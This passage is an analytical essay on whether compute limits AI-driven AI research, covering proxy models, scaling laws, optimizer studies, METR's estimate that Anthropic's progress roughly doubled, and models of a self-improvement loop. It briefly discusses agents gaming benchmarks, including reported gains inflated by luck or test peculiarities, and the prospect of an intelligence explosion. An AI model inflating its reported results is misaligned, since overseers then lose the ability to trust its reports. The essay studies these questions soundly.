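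Even with $4.5 billion for everything except final runs, OpenAI could not have tested many ideas near full size. At $2 an hour, that sum buys 2.25 billion GPU-hours. If the company had spent all of it on testing ideas for GPT-4.5, the formula would give these numbers:

| Size of the test model | GPU-hours per run | Ideas tested, with three seeds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as GPT-4.5 | 185 million | 4 |
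| Half | 46 million | 16 |
| A tenth | 1.85 million | About 400 |
| A hundredth | 18,500 | About 40,000 |

The true numbers were much lower because the money also had to cover everything else. Someone therefore has to decide which ideas to test at large scale. At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen does part of this job. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he described ranking about 300 internal projects.

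OpenAI's compute has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, and it used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development. The added compute allows many more small experiments, but it makes the final run easier to repeat only if that run stays the same size. Developers have usually used extra compute to train larger models.

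### Substitutes for the full-size run

Researchers have three main ways to avoid completing a large training run to check an idea. They can test the idea on a small model, fit a curve to the results of several small models and extend it to larger ones, or stop unpromising runs early.

#### Small proxy models

A proxy model is a small model that stands in for a large one. Researchers who use one assume that the method that works better on the small model will also work better on the large one. This can fail because the right settings change with size. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. In a wider layer, more small changes add up, so the same learning rate has a bigger effect on the layer's output and can make training unstable.

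A method called μP corrects for this by setting learning rates so that each layer's output changes by about the same amount at any width. With the common optimizer Adam, a layer four times as wide gets about a quarter of the learning rate. Researchers can then tune settings on a small model and reuse them on one that is orders of magnitude larger.

The theory behind μP is exact only for extremely wide layers. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the best learning rate for some newer optimizers still drifted at realistic widths until they added further corrections. The drift doesn't always matter. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) found that the best learning rate for one of these optimizers was unstable when training GPT-2, but the loss was so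 flat around the best value that the small model's setting was nearly as good.

An agent may not check whether findings from a small model still hold for a larger one. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters, then moved on to one with 22 million and a harder data set. It kept its old settings without comment, and several turned out to be wrong for the new setup. Removing mixup, a technique that blends training images, had raised the small model's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points, but putting it back raised the larger model's by 0.77. The agent rechecked its earlier findings only after a person prompted it. The data set had also changed from 10 categories to 100, which may explain the reversals better than model size does. The proposed remedy, which is easy to automate, is for the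 agent to label each finding with the model and data it came from and retest the most important ones whenever either changes.

#### Scaling laws

A single small model can't show whether a gain is growing or shrinking. Researchers therefore train models of several sizes and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results. A common form is

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and *A* and α are fitted to the data. With an α of 0.093, which one recent study measured for small Transformers, ten times as much compute reduces the removable part of the loss by about 19%. To compare two methods, a researcher fits a curve for each and extends both to the size that matters. This assumes that the curves keep their shape and that every model in the fit had good settings.

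Because the loss falls so slowly, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated compute. Qiu and colleagues note that α can be as low as 0.05 when the loss is fitted without *E*, and a 2% change in loss then changes the estimated compute by about 40%. A method that saves 10% of the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.5%, and a slightly wrong learning rate can easily hide that improvement.

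Predictions of loss can be fairly accurate. *ArchSpace* (2026) trained billion-parameter models on up to 130 tokens per parameter, although the curve it used to predict their loss had been fitted to runs of at most about 10 at that size. The curve predicted too high a loss every time, by about 1% on average. That error matters because all the recipes tried finished within 1% of the lowest loss. The curve might still rank recipes correctly, since its errors all went in the same direction. However, the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score.

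One extrapolation from small training runs misled the field for about two years. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI published a scaling law which implied that, as compute grows, developers should enlarge the model much faster than the training text. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models, and partly to how his group counted parameters and scheduled the start of training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculate that the two laws give about equally efficient training within the range that Kaplan's group tested, so the error was hard to detect from small runs. With the compute that developers had in 2023, following the newer law would have been 3.7 times as efficient. It is unclear how many developers followed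 the older law.

#### Stopping early

Researchers can save a lot of compute by stopping bad runs early. If they stop four out of five runs a quarter of the way through training, the average run uses 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of the compute of a full run, so they can test 2.5 times as many ideas with the same compute. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) reports a gain of up to 2.4 times from stopping runs automatically when training a small language model on one chip.

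Comparing methods partway through training assumes that the one ahead will still be ahead at the end. Researchers normally lower the learning rate late in training, and the loss then drops quickly, but by different amounts for different methods. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times during this stage, and they recommend comparing only finished runs. A researcher can finish a shorter run, with its own drop in learning rate, but that is also a proxy for the full run, using less text instead of fewer parameters.

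#### Promoting ideas in stages

Developers can combine these methods. Andrej Karpathy expects the leading companies to have groups of agents tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", as Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop*. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas at 7 GPU-hours each, the best ten at 70 each and the best one at 700, with one seed per test. Each stage takes 700 GPU-hours, so the search takes 2,100, compared with 70,000 for testing all 100 ideas at the largest size. However, the team never learns whether any of the 90 ideas it dropped first would have done well at that size.

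### Gains that shrink as models grow

Optimizers are a good test of whether small-scale results hold at larger scales, because researchers have proposed many and compared them at several sizes. The standard optimizer is AdamW, a variant of Adam. Papers on alternatives often claim that the new optimizer trains a model up to twice as fast as AdamW.

Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters, using between one and eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then measured

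speed-up = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss ÷ tokens the new optimizer needs

If AdamW needs 28 billion tokens to reach a loss that another optimizer reaches with 20 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

Many of the claimed gains came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned old one. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, they no longer improved benchmark results. AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon, one of the best new optimizers, averaged 67.0%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

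Qiu and colleagues argue that the gains don't have to shrink. They found a speed-up of about 1.4 for Muon and two similar optimizers at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, when they adjusted the settings correctly for each size. With incorrect adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. They suspect that poor settings at the larger sizes explain most of the conflicting results. This is plausible for the earlier study, despite its careful tuning, because its 1.2-billion-parameter models used settings predicted from smaller ones, and the researchers checked those predictions with a full search only for AdamW.

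Some of the same researchers later found a partial fix. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) kept the overall size of each block of parameters, and of each update to it, constant during training. With this change, Muon was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as the usual methods, measured in tokens, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. So the shrinking gain came at least partly from how people used the new optimizers. Getting this far on one question took nine months and several careful studies, on models that are tiny by commercial standards.

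The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a variant of Muon, an optimizer that came out of the nanoGPT speedrun. This is good evidence that an idea from a small public contest can work at full size. The run doesn't show how much compute Muon saved, because measuring that would take a second run of the same size with AdamW.

The answer can also depend on whether researchers count training steps or hours. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested Muon on diffusion models, which generate images or video, with between 1.3 billion and 15 billion parameters. After the same number of steps, Muon was ahead of AdamW at every size, and its best results on a standard measure of output quality were 13–19% better. But each Muon step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time at all four sizes. Muon's gain partly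 or completely disappeared when measured in hours. Better engineering might recover some of it, since Wen, Hall and colleagues cite earlier work that kept the extra computation per step below 10%.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of the most important improvements look modest in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, which many language models used before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers put the ratio at about 77 for the amounts of compute in use in 2017.

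Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 had reduced the compute needed for a given result. At 2023 compute budgets, the reduction was about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text for 3.7, and everything else they included for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88% of the total.

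These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, so small errors in the fitted curves would change the totals a lot. An earlier estimate by other researchers put the total at 22,000 times. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow its gap with the Transformer. The pattern for small budgets is more certain because Gundlach and colleagues measured much of it directly. Most of the newer components they tested on small models each saved less than half of the compute, and their advantages overlapped.

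A staged search is poorly suited to finding another design like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Suppose a new design needs 25% more compute than the old one in a 7-GPU-hour test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would be 1.6 times as efficient as the old design at 70 GPU-hours and 3.2 times as efficient at 700. A team that promotes only the winners of the first stage would reject it before seeing those gains. Testing each idea at two or three small sizes and promoting those that improve fastest would help, but it takes more compute and needs precise measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that even after such a design is found, the gains are limited until developers have enough compute to use it.

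### Whether agents' improvements transfer

The evidence that agents' own discoveries carry over to larger models is encouraging, but most of it covers small increases in model size. Over two days, Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes sped up the training of a larger, but still small, model by 11%. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent searched for rules for selecting training text, using a small GPT-2 model to score each rule. After a few hundred attempts, it found rules that beat methods designed by people and also worked on several larger models.

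The attempts closest to commercial training have had mixed results. AlphaEvolve's kernel worked on Gemini, but a kernel does the same arithmetic in a model of any size, so it avoids most of the uncertainty about whether small-scale results hold in larger models. The weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 brought no clear gain. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the optimizers its agents found in the speedrun would scale or that anyone would use them in real training. A fair test would try many of the agents' discoveries at a much larger size, including some that looked mediocre at the small size. Such a test would be expensive because large training runs need so much computing power, which is also why developers experiment on small models.

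### Getting more from each run

Agents can write code and propose ideas much faster than people, but they don't increase the number of chips a company has for running experiments. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish". The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

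That month, new security rules cut the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59% within a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of uses for any spare capacity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an economic model in which unlimited AI labour with fixed compute speeds up software progress by at most about 30 times, though that figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

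The main reply is that better AI can learn more from the same compute. In the formula, it can lower *c* by designing experiments that use less compute, lower *n* by making them more precise, or skip ideas that won't work. *TasteVal* supports this, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as human experts with less than half the GPU-hours. In the nanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect compared its agents after equal numbers of experiments instead of equal amounts of time. The order barely changed, and Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 still led, which shows that they got more out of each experiment and didn't just run more of them.

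AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, summarises a talk about Aiden, an agent that ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days as a competition entry. Aiden set about 15% of the competition's records with at most 4% of the visible compute. This is only weak evidence that the agent was more efficient than a skilled person, because much of the other competitors' compute may not have been visible and some of them were probably beginners.

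Catching errors before a run is another way to save compute. OpenAI says its agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. Fewer failed jobs and less waiting would also leave fewer chips idle. If experiments kept chips busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, the same hardware would do 50% more work.

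Sometimes an agent can replace a training run with a much smaller calculation. In one speedrun attempt, Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, far worse than the 3.31 of its usual method. It then built a tiny artificial problem with a known answer, reproduced the failure there, and found that the program was moving almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error. After Kimi K3 fixed the bug, the loss fell to 3.57. This was still worse than the usual method, so Kimi K3 rejected SOAP based on the results of a working version.

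Small calculations can also be misleading. In another attempt, Kimi K3 used a simulation to improve a step inside Muon until it was almost mathematically perfect. In the real training run, the loss went from 3.287 to 3.289, which is no improvement and possibly slightly worse.

Developers are also trying to predict results without running the experiments. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a language model as a "research world model", which needs little computing power to provide training signals for another model that is learning to choose improvements. The predictions could replace many small runs. They would be hardest to trust for improvements that appear only at large scale, because there are few large runs to learn from.

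All of these savings help less with large models than they seem to. Compute grows with the square of the model's size, so making experiments ten times as efficient lets a developer test ideas on a model only about three times as large for the same money. Testing a full-size model for the cost of testing one a tenth of its size would require making experiments a hundred times as efficient.

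## Whether faster research makes AI improve itself faster

Saving compute on one experiment is worth much more if the savings build on each other. They would do so in a self-improving software loop, where AI improves AI software and the better AI makes the next improvement faster, without more hardware. For the loop to work, agents have to do a large part of the research, and that research has to yield real improvements as well as higher scores. The improved AI also has to do the next round faster, even though the easiest discoveries are gone.

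A company can gain a great deal from AI research assistants without a feedback loop, in which the pace of progress would keep rising. If the assistants double the pace and it then stays there, the company makes as much progress each year as it used to make in two, but it doesn't keep getting faster. A measured speed-up is therefore evidence that the assistants do useful research, but not that the speed-up will grow.

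### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model.

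The 80% figure is the share of code that Claude typed, so an engineer who dictated every detail to Claude would raise it without working any faster. The eightfold figure is based on lines of code, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. People also take on work they would otherwise have skipped when code is easier to produce. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut those errors a thousandfold, but Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company must have valued it at less than four years of an engineer's time.

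The poll avoids this problem by covering only projects that people would have worked on anyway. But respondents had to imagine working without AI, and Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat smaller than they reported.

Outsiders disagree about how much smaller the gain is. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that a true fourfold gain would mean the models were as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered that very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in code and argued that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that each line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and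 others at METR disagree with the argument.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Under this definition, a person still chooses the question and decides what would count as an answer. Consistent with this, high-level planning makes up very little of the agents' output.

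In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This measures running time, so six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent finding a serious bug. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day at public prices, but cost is weak evidence of results.

OpenAI's data on interventions are more useful for judging the self-improvement loop. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. An agent that needs one correction in six hours still saves most of a day, but the loop needs long chains of tasks. If each task has a 50% chance of succeeding without help, a chain of ten will succeed without help about once in a thousand tries.

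OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). Inference code is fairly easy to test, so the high failure rate shows that a task can be checkable and still be too hard for agents.

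### Why productivity is hard to measure

Researchers usually measure a productivity gain with an experiment in which developers do some tasks with AI and others without it. METR began a new one in August 2025 but reported in February 2026 that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing number of developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the developers who benefit most stay away, the experiment understates the benefit.

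Surveys may overstate how much AI tools help. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR has doubts about the size of even the gain in value. Staff surveys at AI companies are no more reliable. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report on its models and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

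Research output has no fixed score, so nobody can settle these disagreements by counting. Researchers can instead use benchmarks to measure the models that the research produces.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR took this approach inside Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

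METR based its measurement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. It compared how fast the index has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
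| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

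METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. The move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may be one of them. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress have sped up, and that two separate straight lines fit the pattern best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model, so the move to these models could explain part of the speed-up even if AI were not speeding up its own development. It can't easily explain all of the speed-up, because reasoning models were already common well before October 2025.

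*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the analysis behind this finding because Anthropic redacted it. The company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

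The assessment also describes AI as far from able to improve itself without people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The doubled pace therefore comes from people and agents working together.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration at twice the earlier pace. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"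 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The index's reliance on tasks with a fixed score is a more important weakness here than the width of its interval, because those are also the tasks that agents improve most easily. A company whose agents got much better at raising scores, and no better at anything else, would show rapid acceleration on the index. METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later study of public models, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

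### When part of the work stays slow

Whether a doubled pace can keep rising depends partly on the work that agents don't speed up. Computer designers have a rule for this, called Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original working time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times as fast that share gets done. Suppose agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 days of agents' work and 20 days of people's, making it about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the agents took no time, the people would still need 20 days, so the project could be at most five times as fast.

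Making the same agents another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping them at the original tenfold speed but giving them half of the remaining human work raises it to 5.3. Agents have improved greatly at tasks with a fixed score, such as making training code run faster, but this mostly raises *s*, their speed-up on the work they already do. To raise *p*, the share of the work they do, they would have to be extended to work that is hard to check.

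Unreliable agents can also make the human part longer. If people spend twice as long checking results and choosing among them, the project takes 8 + 40 = 48 days, and the speed-up falls to 2.1. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. It already uses an automated reviewer, and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public service.

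Amdahl's law treats the human share as fixed, but in practice better models take over more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI research, therefore separates efficiency, which lets AI do more research with the same chips, from capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another, and the human-only tasks still limit progress if only efficiency improves. Under Amdahl's law, each halving of the human share doubles the maximum speedup, from 5 times to 10 and then to 20. This kind of loop can continue only as long as new models keep learning tasks that earlier ones couldn't do, and those tasks increasingly lack a reliable check.

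### When compute stays fixed

A company could automate all the human work and still have to wait for its experiments. Economists describe how well one input can replace another by an elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on research labour and compute, a standard model is

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour includes the work of both people and agents, and the model sets both inputs to 1 at the start. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of labour times compute. If compute stays fixed, the results are:

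| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1 time | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law when half the work becomes 100 times faster. At an elasticity close to 0, extra researchers have nothing to do because every chip is already running an essential experiment. Forethought discusses a ceiling of about 30 times, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83 with equal weights, so fairly small differences in elasticity lead to very different outcomes.

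Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got two conflicting estimates of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Their baseline model suggests that the two are strong substitutes, in which case a shortage of chips needn't stop the loop. Their second model accounts for the growing compute needed for experiments at the scale of the leading models, and its estimate is about 0. If a company's research compute and its largest training runs both grow fourfold, it can run four times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more experiments near full size than before.

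The first model is therefore closer to the truth if researchers can trust small experiments to predict results at full scale, and the second is closer if they have to confirm important ideas near full size. Whitfill and Wu caution that their data on research compute and wages are limited, so neither estimate is precise.

#### What the doubled pace implies

METR's assessment provides an indirect test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates the gain in labour needed to explain the doubled pace. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.

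Cotra then assumes an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, so research labour has to grow by the square of this speed-up, or four to nine times. Because discoveries also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, Cotra guesses that the gain today is about ten times. This is like giving each researcher ten working days for every day that passes. It is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team has to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times with internal models.

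The match with staff reports is weak support, because such reports have been hard to trust and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. Still, the calculation implies that AI can't have doubled Anthropic's pace just by making researchers about twice as productive, which is the gain METR's survey participants reported for themselves in March. Either Anthropic's researchers gain much more than those participants did, or something else has contributed a lot.

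Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that much of the speedup comes from compute for experiments. More productive researchers have more ideas worth testing, so a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for them. Greenblatt had proposed a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs triple, progress triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half.

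The dispute affects what the doubled pace shows about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, writes that only growth in labour has accelerated, not growth in compute, and concludes that an extreme compute bottleneck is ruled out. At an elasticity near 0, extra labour alone could not have sped up anything. If Tadepalli is right, compute grew alongside labour, and the doubled pace is weaker evidence that extra labour can speed up research without extra compute. Anthropic's records of its research compute could settle much of this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, but this doesn't settle the question because compute for experiments is a separate quantity.

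### When discoveries get harder

Even with plenty of compute, AI self-improvement can slow down if each improvement takes more work than the last. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the condition for acceleration central to the debate. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort so far doubles. If better software increases research labour in proportion, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. When *r* is 1, the pace stays constant because the added labour offsets the added difficulty.

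Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 3.2 months |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. On that evidence, diminishing returns wouldn't prevent acceleration, but according to the paper, the data are limited and the assumptions stylised. The table shows how much the speed of the loop varies even within this range.

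The simple condition also assumes that nothing but labour limits research. Davidson breaks the loop into three stages that make it easier to see what else matters: better AI provides more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. A rough version of the condition needs one number for each stage:

*b* × *a* × *r* > 1

A 1% improvement in AI raises research labour by *b*%, and a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by *a*% if compute stays fixed. The simple condition assumes that *a* and *b* are both 1. If *a* is 0.55, Greenblatt's weight, and *b* is 1, then *a* × *b* × *r* is 0.66 when *r* is 1.2 and 1.05 when *r* is 1.9, so the loop would fade at the low estimate and barely accelerate at the high one. If *b* is 2, the results are 1.3 and 2.1, so the loop would accelerate at both. These figures assume that the estimates of *r*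 describe returns to labour and compute together. If they describe labour alone, they already include the limit on compute, and multiplying by *a* counts it twice.

The value of *a* also changes as the loop runs. In the model with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, *a* starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.09 once labour has grown tenfold, because compute has become the scarce input. With an elasticity of 0.83, it falls only to about 0.39. A loop could therefore speed up for a while and then stall. Davidson thinks bottlenecks that appear later are the most plausible kind, and the doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't rule them out.

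*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that agents also need compute to run. A company that runs more agents as AI researchers has fewer chips left for their experiments, unless the agents become more efficient.

How well each step of research can be checked affects different parts of these models:

| Research step | How checkable it is | Where it enters the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
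| Building and running experiments | Mostly | Raises *p* and *s* in Amdahl's law, and *b* in the loop |
| Reading noisy results | With enough repeated runs | Sets how much compute each idea takes, and so affects *a* |
| Confirming results at large scale | Only at great cost | Lowers the elasticity, and so *a* |
| Choosing questions | Hardly at all | Keeps part of the work human, and affects how much real progress each experiment yields, and so *r* |

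Gaming breaks the loop at a different point, by making improvements look larger than they are. Suppose agents report a 10% gain in each of ten rounds, but half of every gain comes from luck or from peculiarities of the test. The reported gains compound to 2.6 times the original performance, but the agents that do the next round of research are only 1.6 times as good as the originals.

### The case for acceleration

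Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled while people still steer the agents and choose the questions. The argument is that if partial automation can do that, each further task agents learn will add to an already high pace. Davidson was surprised by how much research labour a moderate improvement in AI had produced, which suggests a high *b*. The estimates of *r* are above 1, and METR saw no obstacle in the coming year. The argument also doesn't need agents to have excellent research taste soon. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

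One year at a doubled pace, though, is as consistent with a one-time increase as with the start of continuing acceleration. The estimates from Anthropic's index run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, too wide a range to show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the year. The tasks that agents have taken over so far are also the easier ones to check. Agents barely improved on existing techniques in InnovationEval and gave up on good ideas early in tests by Kirgis and colleagues, so they may not take over the remaining tasks as quickly. Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far, but the doubt is about capabilities that nobody can measure well. Davidson became more confident in a feedback loop after METR's report but still thinks either outcome is possible.

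### The case against it

Someone who doubts the loop can argue that even if agents soon write nearly all the code and run nearly all the experiments, the remaining steps would set the pace, and those depend more on chips and time than on intelligence. If important ideas need testing near full size, the elasticity is close to 0 and more AI labour adds almost nothing. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that a loop based on software alone is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. The loop would be even harder to sustain if some algorithms help only at a scale the company can't reach. Large experiments are also the best protection against false improvements, so a company that skips them to save compute risks building on gains that aren't real.

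This argument is weaker if developers don't have to confirm ideas one at a time. A company can put twenty promising changes into a training run it had already planned and learn whether the combination works. It won't learn which changes helped, but the next model may still be better. Agents can also get more out of small experiments, as they did in *TasteVal*, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for experiments has to grow as fast as the largest runs. The argument also assumes a fixed stock of chips, but companies are still buying more. Growth that relies on new chips can be very fast, though it isn't a pure software loop.

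Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never led to further acceleration. If progress settled at that pace, that would be consistent with compute limiting the feedback loop. The argument that compute is the limit would be hard to defend if progress kept accelerating while compute for experiments grew no faster than before, and if the new models also improved at work that isn't measured by benchmarks.
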